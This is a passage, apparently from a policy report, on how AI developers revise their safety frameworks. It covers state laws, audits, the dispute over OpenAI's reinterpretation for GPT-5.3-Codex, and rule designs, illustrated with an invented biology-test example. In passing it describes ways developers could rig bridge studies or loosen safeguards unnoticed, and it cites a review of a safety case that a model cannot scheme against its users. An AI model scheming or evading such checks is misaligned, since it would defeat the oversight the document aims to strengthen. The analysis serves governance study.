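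The Commission can fine a company for breaking the AI Act, but failing to follow a voluntary code isn't automatically a breach of the Act.

### What a company can do within these rules

None of the three state laws distinguishes strengthening a framework from weakening it, so a company that adds a threshold has the same paperwork as one that deletes a threshold. The paperwork is light because the laws set no standard for a justification and don't require a list of deleted commitments. Anthropic's one-line explanation for rewording its weapons threshold in May might well satisfy them.

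The laws therefore add very little to J, the burden of justification in the earlier inequality. They are equally unlikely to stop anyone from improving a biology test or dropping one. They also do little to help reviewers tell an improvement from a removal, since California doesn't assign anyone to read the justification.

The 30-day period for publishing changes creates another gap. A company could loosen its framework, release a model under the new version and publish it four weeks later. An official might argue that the published text still applied in the meantime, but the laws don't settle this. The company would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release, so an attentive reader might notice that something had changed. A company that revised its framework as often as Anthropic did this spring could even replace a version before the deadline for publishing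 it.

Of the four sets of rules, the European code comes closest to treating improvement differently, because it alone puts direct pressure on a company to replace an outdated method. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes a principle that signatories will often need methods that are "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A saturated test can't rule out anything, so a signatory that kept relying on one would have trouble defending the choice.

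It is weaker protection against loosening. The state of the art depends partly on what other developers do, so if every leading company drops its promise to pause, a new framework without one may look up to date.

### The developers' own rules

Anthropic's rules for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy are stricter than SB 53's, since the board must approve every change and the company must publish it before it takes effect. Anthropic promises to log all changes on its website and in the policy. Publishing redlines seems to be customary but not required, since Anthropic published none for version 3.0.

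Anthropic's descriptions of its changes show how much might depend on the meaning of "material". It called version 2.2, which excluded more insiders from its security standard, "a minor revision". It also described the changes in version 3.1 as minor, although one settled which of two meanings its AI research threshold had. A company that judged changes the same way under SB 53 could decide that neither was material and publish no justification.

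Other developers have been less systematic. OpenAI's list of changes in April 2025, for example, was incomplete.

### The first compulsory audits

California's legislators also considered requiring independent audits from 2030, but they dropped the requirement to address opposition to SB 53, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Illinois will therefore be the first state to require the kind of compliance review that could cause ossification, whereas the White House pledges are voluntary.

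The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require the auditor to check compliance with its whole section on frameworks, which includes both the company's duty to follow its framework and the rule on revisions. The auditor will therefore have to check whether the company reviewed its framework that year and justified any material changes on time, but won't have to judge whether the justification was good.

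The law gives auditors some room for common sense. They have to report whether the company "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and explain the company's reasons. If Anthropic had switched to better autonomy tasks under this law, rather than in 2024, an auditor could have recorded the deviation and explained that the new tasks were probably stronger. The Attorney General could still seek a penalty, because the law makes no exception for improvements. A fine for running a better test seems unlikely, but a company's lawyers would probably tell staff not to use the new test until the framework had been updated.

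Auditors must also assess the company's internal controls in detail and follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Since AI has no such standards, auditors may borrow from accounting, where yes-or-no controls are normal. Of the current rules, this one is probably the most likely to make an outdated test hard to remove.

But Illinois's audits may never happen. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

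### Anthropic's separate legal framework

An audit can only preserve procedures that appear in the audited document. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. In its announcement, Anthropic said the voluntary policy would continue to describe its view of best practice, even where that went beyond or differed from the law.

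The Midas Project considers the legal document much thinner. Gallagher writes that it sets out levels of risk but doesn't attach binding safeguards to them. Gallagher also writes that an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant because the framework "was designed to be easy to pass", and infers that Anthropic treated the law as a reason to minimise its commitments and that other companies will do the same.

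California law requires a company only to describe its approach, but the company can face a penalty for breaking a specific promise in its legal framework. Companies therefore have an incentive to make fewer specific promises, since each extra one adds some legal risk and brings no legal benefit.

But the fines are too small to explain much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes 50 specific promises, has a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year, and pays the full $1 million for one breach in five. Its expected fines are 50 × 0.05 × 0.2 × $1 million, or $500,000 a year. Cutting the list to ten promises would save $400,000. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion, or about $400,000 every ten minutes. The embarrassment of a state lawsuit would probably worry the company more than the fines. If Anthropic used the same document to meet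 European rules, so would a European fine, since 3% of $20 billion is $600 million.

The timing is also evidence against the idea that enforcement alone makes frameworks vaguer. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary policy two months after publishing the one required by law. No law required it to keep that promise, and the reasons it stated mostly concerned competitors. If both documents contain fewer firm commitments than the old policy did, commercial pressure may explain more of the change than the threat of a fine does.

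The law can also require a company to keep covering a risk that it has dropped from its voluntary policy. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its voluntary policy in version 3.0. The framework it needs under SB 53 still has to cover them, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with such weapons.

Gallagher's inference is plausible but rests mainly on one company. OpenAI has also written a separate document for Californian and European requirements, which suggests that splitting may become common. But a separate document isn't necessarily vaguer, and a company may just want to avoid amending its main policy whenever a legislature passes a law.

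Because the Responsible Scaling Policy is separate from Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the law apparently didn't require a published justification for dropping the promise to pause, though Anthropic explained the decision anyway. Anthropic is free to change this voluntary policy, but it could get into legal trouble for falsely claiming to follow it, because SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

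This arrangement makes ossification less likely. If the biology test appears only in the voluntary policy or a system card, staff can replace it without changing the document that the auditor checks. However, the audit then gives the public very little assurance about how the company tests for biological weapons.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also avoid revising a rule by reinterpreting it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under the Preparedness Framework.

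OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but later in the report acknowledged that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that OpenAI had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

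Gallagher reports no official ruling on who was right and notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release. If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework at the time, only California's Attorney General could have brought a case under SB 53. The law's exception for reasonable, good-faith mistakes applies to misleading statements and doesn't mention failures to follow a framework, so a sincere misreading might not have protected OpenAI. But a court would first have had to decide what the framework meant.

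OpenAI's interpretation was also hard to apply in practice, because it made the full safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, which the company said it had no robust way to test for. Treating that condition as met until a test existed would have been inconvenient but cautious. OpenAI's approach instead let it release the model without the full safeguards.

The dispute exposes a weakness in rules that apply only when a framework's text changes. If OpenAI had added the words "and long-range autonomy" to its framework, it would probably have made a material modification and had to publish a justification within 30 days. OpenAI instead argued that the condition had been there all along, so it didn't have to change the text. Vague wording makes this argument easier, so companies can loosen their practice without producing a new version to compare with the old one.

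### How much detail should the law require?

More detailed frameworks would leave less room for such arguments, but they would go out of date sooner. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, list the level of detail among the early choices that will affect for years how California manages AI risks. They say that a government that acts too early "risks entrenching ineffective policies", while one that waits could leave people exposed to serious harm.

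They prefer letting companies design their own safety practices, making them disclose the evidence behind these practices, and giving public bodies the power to check. They regard SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for better laws. This is a reason for the state not to write a detailed list of tests now. But officials can't check much if a framework contains only general intentions.

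Dean Ball, who was on the Carnegie report's advisory group and now works at OpenAI, has argued that SB 53's openness may be a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to set the best standards. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but thinks the companies have shown that they shouldn't either. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state agency that receives incident reports under SB 53, so people with quite different interests contributed to the report.

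New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" will soon provide some evidence. Companies that want to use one document in every state will have to meet it from January 2027. But readers may not see all the extra detail. A commentator in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* expects companies to redact their frameworks more heavily than the reports they publish with each model.

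The laws also contain numbers that could go out of date. All three states use 10²⁶ operations to decide which models to cover, but better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to this definition by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, but only the legislature can make them. In Europe, on the day the final version of the code came out, the people who drafted its safety chapter published a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu asking the Commission to set up a way of updating it.

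## Which rules for change would let improvements through and stop weakening?

No current law on AI safety frameworks distinguishes between revisions that lower protection and those that raise it. Companies, researchers and campaigners have proposed several designs that might. The biology test is a convenient way to compare them, though the numbers here are invented.

A developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 60% on a biology test. The company's best model now scores 97% and its small, cheap model scores 92%, so the test is saturated. The company has built a harder test, on which the same models score 40% and 20%, and it needs a new pass mark, the score at which safeguards become compulsory. In a bridge study, older models that scored about 60% on the old test scored about 8% on the new one. A panel of biologists recommends 35%, based on the danger itself.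 A manager suggests 60%, the number already in the framework.

| Pass mark on the new test | Source | Best model (40%) | Small model (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Bridge study | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| 35% | Panel of biologists | Safeguards | No safeguards |
| 60% | Same number as before | No safeguards | No safeguards |

The 8% mark keeps the old level of protection. The 60% mark removes nearly all of it, although anyone comparing the two documents would see the same number in both. The 35% mark is harder to judge because it protects less than the old promise did, but the biologists may be right that a model scoring 20% can't help anyone build a weapon. A good rule would let the 8% mark through quickly, block the 60% mark, and require competent review of the 35% mark.

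### Fixing the protection and leaving the method open

A framework can promise a level of protection without mentioning tests. Anthropic does something similar with its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The details may change, but the company promises to keep measures that are "equally or more robust" and to publish updates in its Risk Reports. In the example, the framework would promise safeguards for any model that could significantly help novices make a biological weapon, so the evaluations team could start using the harder test right away.

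This design is the fastest and the weakest against loosening, because the company decides what counts as equally robust. A developer that wanted the 60% mark could conclude that a model scoring 40% doesn't give "significant" help. It could do this without changing the text of its framework, as OpenAI did when it reinterpreted its own rule for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company expecting its measures to evolve could specify which sources of new information it will rely on, how it will choose between measures, and who is responsible for adopting them. A compliance reviewer could then check that the company had consulted its biologists before setting the pass mark, and the company could still change the test. This is only a partial fix, because the company could consult the biologists and ignore their advice.

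### Sorting changes by direction

Gallagher complains that current law has no barrier to weakening safety procedures. Nuclear and banking regulators have such barriers, but to copy them, AI regulators would need a way to tell which revisions weaken a procedure.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) offers some evidence that this is feasible. The study traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers. It counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences. Language models did much of the sorting into stronger, weaker, removed, relocated and new commitments, and three repeat runs agreed closely with one another (about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But the models all came from Anthropic and followed the same codebook, so they may have shared the same mistakes,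 and no human sorted the changes independently of Zhu.

Classifying changes by their wording wouldn't settle the biology case, since the text says "60%" both before and after. Whether the change strengthens or weakens the commitment depends on the bridge study. The rule should therefore treat any change of test as a reduction until the developer shows otherwise. Zhu similarly counted a change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as a weakening. Under this rule, the 8% mark could take effect once the bridge study was finished, while the other two would need approval.

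A developer could rig the bridge study by testing the older models with its best tools, so that they might score 15% on the new test instead of 8%. It could then set the mark at 15% and test new models with ordinary tools, so that fewer of them reached it. An auditor would have to check that the developer used the same tools on both the older and the new models.

There is no AI regulator to give or refuse approval, so for now the company's own board would decide, and it may want the small model released as much as the managers do.

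### Agreeing on the replacement in advance

Drug makers can have a regulator approve the plan for a change before anyone knows the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar for AI audits, where auditors would register their questions, measures and criteria for success before running an evaluation.

A protocol might let the company replace the biology test once two successive models had scored above 90%. The company would have to run both tests on at least six models with the same tools, let the auditor choose half of the models, and set the new mark at the score equivalent to the old mark. The protocol could be negotiated long before anyone needed the new test, because saturation is one of the more predictable events in AI.

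A protocol mostly avoids the problem that led Anthropic to stop having its board approve tests in advance, because the approver agrees to a rule for choosing tests and doesn't have to see each one. But it is hard to prove that the company wrote the protocol before trying the test. A developer that had already run the new test in private would know which criteria produced a convenient score. An auditor could make that knowledge harder to exploit by supplying some questions the developer hasn't seen.

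The company also can't use such a protocol to approve the 35% mark, because the protocol only reproduces the old level of protection. If the old mark was a poor guess, the company needs another way to correct it.

### Making old tests expire

Under the designs described so far, a company has to justify changing a test but not keeping a useless one. Expiry dates would make it justify both. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) takes the idea from DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, under which an approval lapses unless the applicant shows that it still holds. The paper proposes that AI governance documents list the events that would invalidate them, a date for rechecking them even if none of those events occurs, and the person responsible for starting the recheck.

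*R-BED* (2026) adds a register of evidence, in which each entry has a review date, an optional expiry date and a list of triggers. When the model or its tools changed, staff might only have to record the change, or they might have to review the evidence or rerun the test, depending on how large the change was and how much the evidence relied on the altered part. A single change therefore wouldn't cancel all the evidence. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists saturation and contamination (the leaking of test questions into training data) among the possible triggers. A trigger set at 90% would already have forced the company in the example to act.

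*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues that the interval between reviews should depend on how fast each kind of evidence goes out of date. An annual review would have been too infrequent for Anthropic's Cybench hacking test but may be enough for the structure of a safety committee.

The developer could propose the expiry conditions itself. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme against its users, recommends that reviewers make the developer justify how long such an argument will stay valid. The developer should also say what behaviour would invalidate it. The review notes that some of the abilities that would undermine the argument, such as a model's awareness of its situation, also make a product more useful. The developer therefore has a commercial reason to build the abilities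 that would invalidate its safety argument.

An expiry rule can cause loosening if it doesn't specify what happens after a test expires. A company that wanted to drop the biology test could let it lapse without replacing it. The safe default is to treat every model as having reached the pass mark until an acceptable replacement is ready. The company would then have a strong reason to build a better test, since it couldn't release the small model without safeguards until it had one. It would have an equally strong reason to rush through a lax test, so somebody would still have to check the new test's pass mark.

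Auditors also need to know when a trigger has occurred. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined this problem for fairness audits of language models that companies provide online. No document obliged a provider to tell the auditor when it changed a model. Providers could change their stated notice periods at any time, and in both cases that the researchers could check, the provider hadn't kept to them. Auditors working inside an AI company should find out about changes more reliably, but they would still be wise to have a right to notification written into their contract.

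### Asking whether the new test is good enough

Unlike a mechanical rule, an adequacy reviewer can assess the 35% mark. The reviewer would ask how the biologists arrived at it, whether models scoring around 20% had helped anyone in a trial, and whether the company had elicited the model's full ability. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company's practices with regulations and the industry's best practice as well as its own policies. An auditor with that assignment could report both that staff had switched tests before amending the framework and that the new test was better.

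Outside review takes time and money. Anthropic asks the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that a basic audit would take several weeks to a few months and cost $300,000 to $600,000, while a more thorough one could cost $1 million or more. That is too much to pay for one biology test. It would make more sense to have the pass mark checked in a review that is happening anyway, or to call in a specialist only when a company wants to lower protection.

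Adequacy review isn't designed to preserve a company's earlier commitments. If the risk is low under either of two pass marks, a reviewer can honestly approve the less protective one, and several such approvals may leave the company far from its original standard. The reviewer therefore needs to compare a proposed mark with the original as well as the latest one. A developer seeking a laxer test could also pair excellent questions with a laxer pass mark and ask the reviewer to assess only the questions.

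### Reporting the difference between versions

Zhu's less demanding proposal is to require developers to list every material change to a commitment, along with its direction. Developers gave some explanation for eight of the revisions in the study. For 64% of the material changes in those revisions, a reader couldn't tell from the explanation that the particular commitment had changed in that direction. For 30%, there was no hint of the change in the explanation. Developers left weakenings unclear more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%). For example, Google DeepMind removed the example "2x" from its threshold for accelerating AI research while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

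The study also found that three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 newly added commitments. With those included, slightly under half of all the changes were for the worse, which is closer to the mixed record of the major revisions since 2025. It is also hard to tell from these counts how important each commitment was.

An auditor could check the developer's list against the two texts. This would be quick for a minor update, such as Anthropic's version 3.1, in which Zhu found five material changes. It would take longer for version 3.0, which had 86. The list wouldn't block anything, but it would give a compliance reviewer a baseline besides the current text. The reviewer could then report full compliance and add that two of last year's commitments had disappeared.

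A redline alone is easier to abuse, because it marks a moved comma and a deleted promise in the same way and leaves readers to work out whether each change strengthens or weakens the procedure. Small wording changes can matter a lot. Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), found that xAI had replaced firm wording such as "would" with discretionary language in several places between two versions of its framework.

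Even an itemised list could mislead people about the biology test with a true entry such as "Test replaced; pass mark unchanged at 60%". When a developer replaces a test, the list should also give the score on the new test that is equivalent to the old pass mark.

### Having to explain a change

Holden Karnofsky has described a milder kind of friction inside Anthropic. When the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, it published a report explaining why they met its standard. When staff later considered exempting a customer from the filters or changing how the filters worked, people often objected that "we'll have to explain why in our next update on that report". Karnofsky liked this because it generally discouraged changes that increased risk, but didn't rule out any particular change. Anthropic now applies the same idea more widely, and must either keep to the practices described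 in its latest Risk Report or report noteworthy departures from them.

In the earlier cost model, this raises the burden of justification more for some changes than for others. Explaining the 8% mark takes a paragraph and a chart. To defend the 60% mark, somebody has to write that models which needed safeguards last month no longer need them, although the models haven't changed, and most people would be reluctant to sign that.

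The evidence for this effect is one person's recollection, and Karnofsky doesn't describe a proposal that staff dropped because of it. The effect also applies only to changes that people know they are making. For much of the same period, Anthropic ran contractors' chats without its bioweapon filters, and the prospect of having to explain that evidently didn't stop the company.

Explanations can be vague, too. Zhu compared revisions from before and after California began requiring a justification for material changes. The share of changes that readers couldn't properly identify was 60% before and 67% after. There is no sign that the law helped, but with three revisions in one group and five in the other, the comparison doesn't show that it failed. A company can justify a revision at length without listing what it changed, so requiring a justification works better alongside requiring a list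 of changes.

The delays in this table are rough guesses, and they exclude the time needed to build the harder test.

| Design | What the developer must produce | Delay before the 8% mark counts | What happens to the 35% mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed protection, open method | A note in the next report | None | Company decides |
| Sorting by direction | Bridge study | Two or three weeks | Needs approval |
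| Protocol agreed in advance | Protocol, then bridge study | Two or three weeks, after a month or two of earlier negotiation | Needs another route |
| Expiry date | Proof that the old test still works, or a replacement | Depends on who checks the replacement | Needs a separate check |
| Adequacy review | Evidence for the test and the mark | One to three months | Reviewer judges it |
| List of differences | Itemised changes with their direction | A few days | Goes ahead, labelled as a reduction |
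| Public explanation | A few paragraphs | A few days | Goes ahead, with reasons |

### Should there be a presumption against loosening?

Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. He would keep some friction, but less than he met when rewriting Anthropic's policy. But the Midas Project, for which Gallagher writes, has watched companies give up commitments that got in the way of a release, and it wants something to stop them.

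In practice, the two positions agree about most revisions. Neither gives a reason to oppose the harder biology test with the 8% mark, and Karnofsky's gives no reason to adopt the 60% mark, which has no merits. Both also allow outside judges. Anthropic says in its policy that the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

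Karnofsky's approach and a barrier to weakening give different answers on the 35% mark, where the evidence is presented honestly but is uncertain. Karnofsky would ask which mark is more likely to be right, while a barrier to weakening would keep the 8% mark until the company had proved its case.

One argument for the barrier is that people rely on promises. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic recalls that Anthropic employees repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Someone who trusted Anthropic for that reason has lost something even if the new policy is better. This is a good reason to be slow to drop a famous promise to pause, but a much weaker reason to keep a pass mark that hardly anyone outside the company had heard of.

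Williams and Freund, however, argue in their GovAI assessment that today's frameworks won't stay fit for purpose and that the industry shouldn't settle on one approach too early. A presumption against loosening would preserve the mistakes in early frameworks along with the good parts. It could also recreate the pressure on staff that Karnofsky described.

The strength of the presumption should probably depend on how good the reviewers are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that companies propose 100 loosenings and half are sound.

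| Reviewer | Rule | Bad loosenings approved | Sound loosenings refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time | Judge on the merits | 15 | 15 |
| Same reviewer | Refuse unless clearly persuaded | 5 | 25 |
| Right 90% of the time | Judge on the merits | 5 | 5 |

With the weaker reviewer, the presumption blocks ten bad loosenings but also ten sound ones. That is worthwhile if a mistake could help somebody make a biological weapon, especially since a refused company can return with more evidence. The better reviewer stops as many bad loosenings without any presumption and refuses far fewer sound ones. The Midas Project's approach therefore makes more sense until competent outside review exists, and Karnofsky's does after that.

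### What the auditors would need

No single kind of auditor has all the skills needed to judge the biology test. An accounting firm could confirm that the pass mark had changed and that the board had approved it. Specialists in AI evaluation would need to check the bridge study, and biologists would need to say whether 35% was reasonable. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation organisation, though they warn that shared responsibility can make it unclear who is accountable for a mistake.

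A skilled reviewer may still be biased towards the client. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors want to keep large clients, particularly when there are few of them, and that this pressure may be strongest for small auditors. In the example, a biased reviewer would approve the 35% mark whether or not the biologists had good reasons for it, so the company would need a presumption against loosening again.

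Under Anthropic's rules, reviewers of its Risk Reports can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and they shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their success. Reviewers who meet these requirements may be hard to find in a small field where many experts have worked at the leading companies or own shares in them.

Brundage and colleagues would allow experts who own shares to help with an audit, but not lead it, if they disclosed their holdings. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below this with so few frontier developers to audit. They would prefer auditors not to depend on the audited company for payment at all, and wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Under the White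 House accord, however, the companies are hiring their own auditors.

### Who should write the standard?

Gallagher argues that better auditing won't achieve much if companies write the standards themselves. In American accounting, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit supervised by a federal regulator, writes the rules that auditors hold companies to. Gallagher also points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for "regulatory markets", in which a government decides what outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. A licensed body would then set the pass mark for the biology test, and the manager who wanted 60% would have no say.

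A shared standard could also stay in force after it stopped being useful, as password expiry did. Manheim and colleagues would guard against this with a permanent board that keeps revising audit methods. The board would need to work fast, because a company would have to keep using a saturated biology test until the board approved a harder one. Licensed bodies might also be lenient to attract customers, unless the government checked their work.

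The board could avoid much of this by leaving the choice of test to developers and their auditors. It would set the level of protection and the rules for converting a pass mark from one test to another. Developers could then adopt a harder test as soon as they had done the bridge study, which is the freedom Karnofsky wants. But they couldn't lower the level of protection on their own, which is the Midas Project's concern. They would take a proposal like the 35% mark to the board, with the biologists' evidence.
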